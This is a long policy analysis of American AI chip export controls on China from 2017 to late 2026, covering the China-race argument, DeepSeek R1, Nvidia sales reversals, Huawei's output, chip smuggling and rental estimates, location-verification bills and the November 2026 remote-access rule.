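The timing mostly suggests that safety-funded research did not create the race argument. If it had, the argument should have appeared after CSET opened in 2019, and the people using it should have drawn on CSET's or RAND's work. But in 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Also in 2017, the consultancy Booz Allen and CSIS compared the contest over AI to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Zuckerberg's warning to the Senate followed in 2018.

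The available citations don't show much dependence on CSET either. One effective altruist searched the witness list in the 2024 commission's report for organisations close to the movement and found only CSET, which had testified twice. After a quick look at both testimonies, they found nothing that clearly encouraged an arms race. Opponents of the California bill also had little need of CSET, since Andreessen saw AI safety regulation as part of the problem.

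The case is less clear for the version of the argument that took hold among Biden's officials. According to Transformer, many people in Washington came to believe after ChatGPT's release that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting "decisive strategic advantage". People worried about AI safety had discussed these ideas for years. Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the 2013 race model, examined the idea of a decisive strategic advantage at length in *Superintelligence*. In January 2025, Axios reported that senior Biden officials had privately told its reporters that every move aimed to keep China from reaching advanced AI first.

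The wider safety movement probably made the stakes of the race look higher than industry alone would have, at least to officials who took AGI seriously. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both had close ties to the movement, did more to spread this view of the stakes than any CSET paper on chips. Safety-funded research contributed the idea that chips were the way to stay ahead, and some of the officials who acted on it.

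Most later uses of the race with China as an argument against regulation would very likely have happened without the safety-funded research. Companies had made the argument before CSET existed, and they had money at stake. By 2025, Nvidia and David Sacks were even using the race to argue for selling China more of the chips that former CSET researchers had worked to withhold.

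## 2025: DeepSeek, the chip-sale reversals and whether China was slowed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 matched or beat American models on several tests, although DeepSeek had far fewer chips than its American rivals. Critics of the chip controls said the policy had backfired, and defenders replied that it had barely begun to work. Over the next year, the Trump administration banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, and then allowed sales of a much faster chip.

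### Two readings of R1

Jacob Davis had already argued in Jacobin that effective altruists were behind the controls. In February 2025, he added in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* that their policy had sped up the Chinese progress it was meant to slow. Ben Buchanan had told policymakers in a 2020 article to pay more attention to compute. Davis thought Buchanan and his colleagues had "bet on the wrong horse", because the chip shortage caused by the controls had pushed Chinese developers to improve their algorithms until they could match American models with about a tenth of the compute.

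R1 was efficient to train. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's estimates, R1 scored 139 after about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later, got about the same score after nearly 90 times as many operations.

But a company with plenty of chips can be efficient too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140 after about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Every developer saves money by using less compute. Davis's main evidence that the controls prompted the search for efficiency was a "broad suspicion among onlookers". The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody knows how much less DeepSeek would have worked on its algorithms if it had had twice as many chips.

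Better algorithms don't make chips less useful. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company could apply them on a much larger cluster. Davis noted that Nvidia's share price fell from $144 to $118 within days of the release, and complained that the policy experts faced no similar consequences for their mistake. By that summer the shares were worth more than before the fall, so if investors had sold because they doubted the value of compute, those doubts didn't last.

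Defenders of the controls pointed out that DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which BIS didn't restrict until late 2023. R1 was therefore good evidence that the first version of the rule had a loophole, but weak evidence about the corrected version. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

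Later events support the defenders more than Liang's remark does. DeepSeek tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei.

For AI safety, the most worrying version of Davis's argument is that the controls made it harder to find dangerous models by looking for large amounts of compute. That would be true if the controls encouraged methods like DeepSeek's and those methods spread. R1's training took about 4% of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations above which Biden's executive order had required developers to notify the government.

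### The reversals of 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which covered chips and model weights. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies faced few limits on chips. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy the best chips, and most of the rest of the world faced caps on imports. Officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest clusters in places they trusted.

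Biden's officials had described their approach as a "small yard" of critical technologies behind a "high fence". Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the yard gradually grew to include large parts of the chip and computing industries. The diffusion rule would have extended the controls to most of the world. But the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The rule's caps never limited anyone's purchases, so they can't have slowed China.

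The next dispute was over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2023 limits. It does arithmetic slowly, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which matters because a chip generating answers for users often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating with them. In April 2025, the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on chips and orders it could no longer use.

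China had just restricted its exports of rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for strong magnets. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the two governments agreed in June that China would license rare-earth exports again and the United States would lift its new controls and allow licensed H20 sales. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. CSIS thought both sides had misused their controls as "merely bargaining chips".

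Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, likewise thinks the rare-earth restrictions frightened Washington into a détente that may lose the US a long-term advantage. Saif Khan warned in 2019 that Beijing might retaliate against chip controls. BIS said in 2023 that such concerns could not deter it, but in 2025 they did.

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the performance measure in the 2023 rule, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score. BIS put the decision into its regulations in January 2026.

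These reversals are a problem for anyone who supported the controls for safety reasons. A developer that wants to use part of its lead to take precautions has to know roughly how long the lead will last. It can't know that if the president may let its rivals buy the best chips next month to settle a dispute over magnets.

### Keeping China dependent

The main advocates of selling chips to China were Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks in the White House. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Huang's side argued that tighter controls would only make China self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

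The argument depends on Chinese developers preferring Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that they do, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If they can buy Nvidia's chips, they have little reason to put up with Huawei's, so Huawei loses both sales and demanding customers who would find the faults in its software. Epoch AI thinks losing those customers could matter. It describes a possible cycle in which the controls push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, the work exposes faults, and Huawei fixes them, though it thinks the cycle has hardly started.

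Carrick Flynn made nearly the same argument at CSET in 2020, but CSET wanted the United States to sell China chips only while denying it the machines to make its own, and to use the resulting dependence as leverage. Sacks mostly wanted the world to run on American technology. Dependence gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to cut off supplies, but if China thinks that might happen, it has a reason to stop depending on American chips.

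The United States had already cut off chip sales to China once by 2025. In May 2026, it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reported that the deals had stalled because the companies were waiting for the Chinese government's permission. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei, meanwhile, expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion.

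So Beijing turned down the dependence Huang was offering. This suggests that CSET's plan was no longer available by the time Trump tried something like it, but it doesn't prove that the plan would have failed in 2020, when China had fewer alternatives and less reason to expect a ban. According to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), Harding, of CSIS, said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry. Huang had resigned two weeks earlier, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026).

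Even if Beijing had agreed, the policy would have shortened the American lead in the near term. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would have given China more computing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. To take Huawei's customers away, Nvidia would have had to sell China more compute than Huawei could supply. That might preserve an American lead in the 2030s. Which choice is safer depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive, and neither Huang nor Sacks treated that question as urgent.

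### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap between the biggest sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

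The Chinese figures are much less certain than the American ones. Smuggled chips probably make up about a third of China's compute, but Epoch AI's range for them runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Even if the rest of the estimate is right, China's total compute at the end of 2025 could have been equivalent to anywhere from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100s. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used a different Epoch AI dataset of verified computing clusters, treated its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China reveals so little about its data centres.

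A count of chips inside China also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department did not restrict these rentals until it issued a rule in November 2026. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses that rule.

### What Huawei can make

China's own production is the best guide to what it could do if the controls worked perfectly. Huawei is its leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI compared it with Nvidia by estimating how many chips each could make from the memory available to it:

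| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips expected in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading 2026 chip (trillion 4-bit operations a second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, in the newest process each can use | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's compute is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an earlier analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, got a similar figure for 2026. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called very aggressive because it was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. That is a reason to be cautious about expecting China to fail, although the higher output hardly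 changed the ratio because Nvidia was growing too.

Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Ascend chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 750,000 will use a slower kind. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

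These estimates leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and they compare only the chips' rated speeds. Nvidia's better software probably makes the real difference larger. But Huawei does better when chips are compared on how fast they move data instead of how fast they do arithmetic. If Huawei's best 2026 chip sells for about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for about $40,000, both provide the same memory speed per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly wants to run models for customers may therefore be less handicapped than the 4% figure suggests.

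Chinese chips have still won a large share of their home market. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that they will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026. This is compatible with the 4% because the controls made that market much smaller than it would have been. Flynn was right that a ban would send customers to Chinese chipmakers, but the chipmakers haven't yet been able to make enough good chips to take full advantage.

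### How many months behind the models are

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap is the time between a Chinese model's release and the date an American model first reached its score. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released seven and a half months earlier, in April, scored 146.8.

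A small error in the score can change the estimated lag a lot. Epoch AI gives V3.2 a range of about 141 to 147. V3.2 was about five months behind the first American model to score as high if its true score is at the top of that range, and at least ten months behind if it is at the bottom.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI isn't neutral. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Any bias is probably small, though, because CAISI's estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The estimate covers only released models, so it would miss any lead an American developer had with an unreleased one.

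Other estimates of the gap vary more widely. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate by Mozilla in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls.

Some reports say the gap has almost gone. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) covered Stanford University's annual survey of the field, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3%. A small difference in score can still mean a long lag. V3.2 scored only 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month, but was more than seven months behind by the other method.

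Part of China's capability comes from the United States, which further complicates the question for safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They argue that people who want American companies to slow down should ask what the gap would look like during a slowdown. A seven-month lead could allow for a pause of more than seven months if Chinese developers would lose some momentum without new American models to learn from, but not if they are catching up mostly through their own work.

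### China without the controls

None of these measures shows what the controls did, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips. Epoch AI's comparison of models starts in 2023, so it can't show whether the gap grew after October 2022. American companies already led in large language models before then.

A rough calculation gives some idea of the possible effect. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Suppose that China would otherwise have had 20% of the world's new AI compute, double its actual share. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, grew about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Halving the capacity of a developer growing at that rate would set it back about seven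 months.

That is about the size of the gap between the models, but the match could easily be a coincidence. China might have bought less than 20%, since its six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. Or its government might have bought much more. Developers can also partly make up for missing chips with better algorithms and distillation, so the delay in models was probably shorter than the delay in compute.

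The controls were also never fully in force. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s for most of the time until April 2025, and they could smuggle or rent better chips throughout. If the controls seem to have had little effect, that may be because they don't work or because nobody has properly tried them. Their record is therefore weak evidence both for critics who cite R1 as proof of failure and for defenders who promise that the next rule will succeed.

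The self-reliance argument has the same problem. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says that Xi Jinping's drive for technological independence predates the chip controls and isn't a response to them. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* says that American officials tried to keep China "two generations behind" in processors in the early 2000s, and that this encouraged China to try harder to build its own industry. Both can be true, because a government may want independence for decades but get companies to cooperate only when their foreign suppliers become unreliable.

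Some evidence supports this. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he was less worried about China's chip supply than before, and CSIS reported that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards self-sufficiency. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, which describes the meeting, treats this as a sign that the controls had "supercharged" an old ambition. But Ren had good reason to sound confident in front of Xi, and Huawei still depended on stockpiled foreign memory a year later.

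The evidence that American policy held China back is strongest for manufacturing. SMIC can't match TSMC's transistor density because it can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030, so Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. This partly supports CSET's 2020 claim that machines were the best target. Khan's prediction that Chinese factories could fall back to 90 nm looks far too confident, since SMIC now makes 7 nm-class chips, although no government imposed a ban as complete as the one he had in mind.

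But safety-funded research can't take much credit for the most important restriction, the one on ASML's most advanced machine. The first Trump administration was pressing the Dutch to withhold that machine in 2018, before CSET opened. Former CSET staff had more to do with the ban on AI chips, but some chips got through despite that ban, Nvidia designed chips to get around it, and Trump partly reversed it.

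The controls as a whole probably slowed China. They deprived it of a lot of compute and perhaps set the quality of its models back a few months, though the chip ban caused only part of that. The slowdown was smaller than the controls' supporters hoped, but Davis's claim that the controls sped China up is right only if the gain from better algorithms outweighed the loss of compute, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips suggests that it didn't.

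In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report from September 2026, Charles Wessner similarly finds that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. He recommends combining narrower restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. In testimony to Congress, he said that Chinese companies had made substantial progress with their own chipmaking machines and materials, and could now make chips close to the leading edge.

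Wessner was asking whether the controls help the United States stay ahead, and a temporary delay is disappointing for that purpose. A delay might satisfy someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, provided that it covers the years when the most dangerous systems first appear and that developers use it to be more careful. But that person should be wary of Wessner's remedy, because the new investment would use up the time the controls gained if it went into building AI faster.

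## 2025–2026: smuggling, location checks and the test of enforcement

A ban on selling chips to China can slow Chinese developers only if they can't get the same chips another way. By 2025 they could buy chips smuggled in through third countries or rent chips in foreign data centres, which was usually legal. Safety-funded researchers tried to measure the smuggling and proposed tools to stop it, including location checks. Their proposals have since reached Congress, so the claim that export enforcement prepares the way for AI safety rules can now be checked against what governments have done.

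### How many chips reached China

The best-known estimate comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. In a 2023 CNAS paper, they had expected only hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand, to be smuggled in that year.

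Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes:

1. **Resellers.** Smugglers use front companies to buy fairly small batches in third countries and then send them on to China. The model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Seventy sellers with 2,000 chips each, for example, would account for 140,000.
2. **Cloud companies.** A cloud company in a third country buys chips in bulk and diverts some of them. The model assumes between one and ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them.

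They ran the model many times with different values for each input. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20% chance that smugglers used both, and a 5% chance that the whole approach was wrong. The second route helps explain the wide range, because a single cloud company that ordered 50,000 chips and diverted half would add 25,000 to the total.

The estimate drew mainly on investigations by six news outlets and 132 listings for banned chips on Chinese websites. Grunewald and Fist warned that some of the listings were probably fake. They also focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, which may have made the estimate too high. On the other hand, the largest buyers probably don't shop on public websites, so the listings may have missed their purchases.

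In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* extended the count to the end of 2025. Its middle estimate was 660,000 H100s' worth of smuggled chips, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI combined two estimates of the total, one based on evidence of chips leaving legitimate suppliers and the other on evidence of chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100s. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second adjustment is mostly guesswork. If 200,000 of those chips reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 800,000 at a rate of 25%.

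Two cases make up nearly 90% of the 282,000. In one, the Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, so the count could fall a lot if either case proves weaker than it looks.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, 169,000 chips, is close to Grunewald and Fist's, but the two are not fully independent because Epoch AI borrowed part of their model and relied on many of the same news reports. Customs records provide more independent support. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures rarely match, but errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap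 that large.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also used government and corporate records. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that smuggling was large and grew between 2024 and 2025. It probably also shortened the United States' lead. If perfect enforcement had removed a third of China's computing power, a developer whose computing power doubles every seven months would have fallen back by about four months, assuming it found no substitute. However, Chinese companies could rent computing power instead.

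### The chips China could rent

American rules barred companies from sending the best chips to China but let data centres elsewhere buy those chips and rent them to Chinese customers, as TechSpot explained. Biden's diffusion rule, which was abandoned, would have closed this gap.

By May 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries.

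*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the compute that anyone could rent at about 9 million H100s, out of roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total compute available to Chinese companies, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100s, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of that total comes from Chinese chipmakers and foreign clouds, and a smaller share comes from smuggled chips, so stopping smuggling would have left a large part of the supply in place.

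Rented chips undermine efforts to slow China as much as smuggled ones do, but they are easier to supervise. A cloud provider knows who its customer is, can measure how much computing the customer does, and can cut off access after an accident. Nobody outside China can do any of this with a smuggled chip. A safety regulator might therefore prefer that Chinese developers rent chips rather than smuggle them, as long as somebody supervises the rentals.

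### Location checks reach Congress

One of Grunewald and Fist's six recommendations was that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. This kind of location verification mostly works by measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message. They thought BIS could already require it as a condition of export licences.

BIS needed the help, as it spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024 and had one officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposed a less technical remedy, in which the government would certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shippers.

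In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill based on location checks. The CNAS study came out a month later, so it can't have prompted the bill. But IAPS had published its work on location checks in 2024, and the bill's supporters could say that the technology already existed.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the commerce secretary one year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether a chip had been illegally diverted.

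The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The department could require chips to answer location messages, or settle for inspections or statements from the companies that own the chips. An administration that wanted to please Nvidia could therefore obey the law without requiring any new technology.

Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, complains that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can make sure the right chips are there. The criticism is fair, and it would apply equally to inspections under a treaty.

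The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the interview.

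Nvidia also has its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) mentions in its account of the same interview. The software is optional, so it is a poor defence against smuggling, since smugglers have no reason to sign up. It would be more useful if sellers or licensing officials made it a condition of getting the chips.

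In early December 2026, the bill was still pending, one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for tougher chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

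### China's complaint about back doors

The bill caused problems for Nvidia in China long before it came close to passing. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in its H20 chips. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips, and American AI experts who, it said, had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or "kill switches", and argued that adding them would give hackers a way to attack the chips.

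This seems to confirm the fear that China would not trust tools aimed at it. The Chinese government was using the proposed location checks as a reason to distrust American hardware before anyone had required them. People who had hoped to use the same features to verify a treaty had good reason to worry.

But Beijing had other reasons to complain. A security scare would help Huawei win customers. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and it acted only weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Epoch AI notes that China later restricted H20 imports itself. China also held up purchases of the more powerful H200 in 2026, which fits a policy of self-reliance at least as well as a fear of spying.

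It is therefore hard to know how much the proposal reduced trust. China might have discouraged purchases of the H20 anyway, but the American debate gave it a respectable public reason, and foreign buyers with no stake in Huawei could share the concern. If American lawmakers had paired location checks with a way for buyers to inspect the software, the complaint would have been less convincing.

The episode is also weaker evidence about a treaty than about exports. China was objecting to a feature that Americans would control in chips that Chinese companies would own, not to an offer of open designs or monitoring devices that both countries could examine. The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act doesn't offer these either. Its wording covers chips exported to any foreign country, which would seem to include H200s that Nvidia sells legally in China. If the bill passes, Beijing will have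 stronger grounds for the same complaint.

### Who paid for the enforcement research

Open Philanthropy paid for Grunewald and Fist's study. At the time, Grunewald worked at IAPS and Fist worked at CNAS and the Institute for Progress. The paper's front pages describe a CNAS project on AI safety and stability, whose aims include preventing catastrophic AI failures and finding opportunities for compute governance. In the study, Grunewald and Fist argue on national security grounds and say little about those aims.

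The foundation also supported an export-control project at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank in California. *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (May 2025) announced that the project would investigate why companies fail to comply with the controls and design a framework for several government agencies to enforce them together. The announcement said this was needed to protect American security and competitiveness. It did not mention loss of control over AI or using the same framework for safety rules.

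The announcement shows what the donor wanted to fund, but it isn't evidence that the project changed any policy. There is stronger evidence that the CNAS study had influence, since its estimate of 140,000 chips became a standard figure among advocates of stricter enforcement. Both grants suggest that Open Philanthropy had become more comfortable backing specific policy goals than in 2020. They funded work that took the chip controls as given and tried to make them stricter in practice.

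Someone could defend this as safety spending by arguing that a longer lead over China makes AI safer, or that research into cheating would help to police a treaty. Neither argument appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement, and officials could have used the work without accepting either.

### November 2026

Megaspeed became the most important test of enforcement. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI used for its estimate, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China, but a gap of that size would normally justify urgent questions.

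In November, leaks reportedly revealed a personal relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported his resignation on 12 November. Megaspeed promised to cooperate with the American investigation and said that Alice Huang had left in 2025 and no longer had any role there, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026).

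The allegations about the investigation matter more for the export controls than the relationship does. Rhodium Group summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. For months, Commerce also reportedly held up a plan to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. On 23 November, after the scandal broke, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list.

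If these reports are right, the main problem was that officials already had grounds to investigate Megaspeed but chose to wait. Better tracking technology would not have solved that. Nvidia had already counted Megaspeed's servers, and Bloomberg compared that count with the company's imports. A chip register with inspections would allow roughly the same comparison. Location checks might have shown where the missing chips went.

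The scandal probably also hastened a much broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's report, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

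The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains its main parts:

1. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, and to foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies.
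2. Compute is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 on BIS's measure of total processing performance. Data centres that work together as one system count together.
3. The requirement also applies if an owner later starts using the chips for such customers. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.
4. Companies need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. There is an exception for buyers with headquarters in the United States, but the supplier has to report those shipments.

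The limit is low enough that the rule covers much more than the largest training runs. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan would be at about 20 times that, even if a B200 counted for no more than an H200. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H200s could do in about five months as much arithmetic as DeepSeek used to train R1.

BIS can still grant licences, so the effect will depend on how it treats applications. Rhodium Group estimates that the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027 would be twelvefold rather than sixfold if Washington enforced its rules on rentals and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. By 2030 the gap could range from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending on how many chips China makes. These are scenarios, but they suggest that enforcement could matter as much as the limits BIS sets on individual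 chips.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled middle course is most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. The dispute has also become a fight about the safety movement. David Sacks described Jensen Huang's departure as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. A future president who agrees with him might therefore see the enforcement tools as one faction's project and drop them.

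### Which tools now exist

Several of the tools that researchers proposed in 2023 and 2024 now exist in some form, but they have developed unevenly:

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | What an official could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | In force, with seven additions in November | Which companies sellers must avoid |
| Limits on renting to Chinese customers | In force since 19 November | Who is renting, and how much compute they have |
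| Records of chip shipments | Partial: exempt shipments to five countries | Where some American companies keep their chips abroad |
| Location verification | Nvidia has optional monitoring software; a bill is pending | Whether a chip is roughly where it should be |
| Full chip register | Proposal | Who owns each chip |
| Offline licensing | Research designs | How much work a chip has done |
| Proof of training | Research designs | What a developer has trained |

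The tools in force are mostly traditional export controls, enforced through paperwork. Tools that depend on new technology are optional or still in development, and the one that could show what a developer is training is among the furthest from use. This is what one would expect if governments build only the tools they need to enforce export controls.

No government is publicly known to have used any of these tools to find a dangerous training run, enforce a safety test or verify an agreement. The tools may have helped safety indirectly by limiting China's compute, but smuggling and rentals weakened that effect until at least November 2026. The new rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

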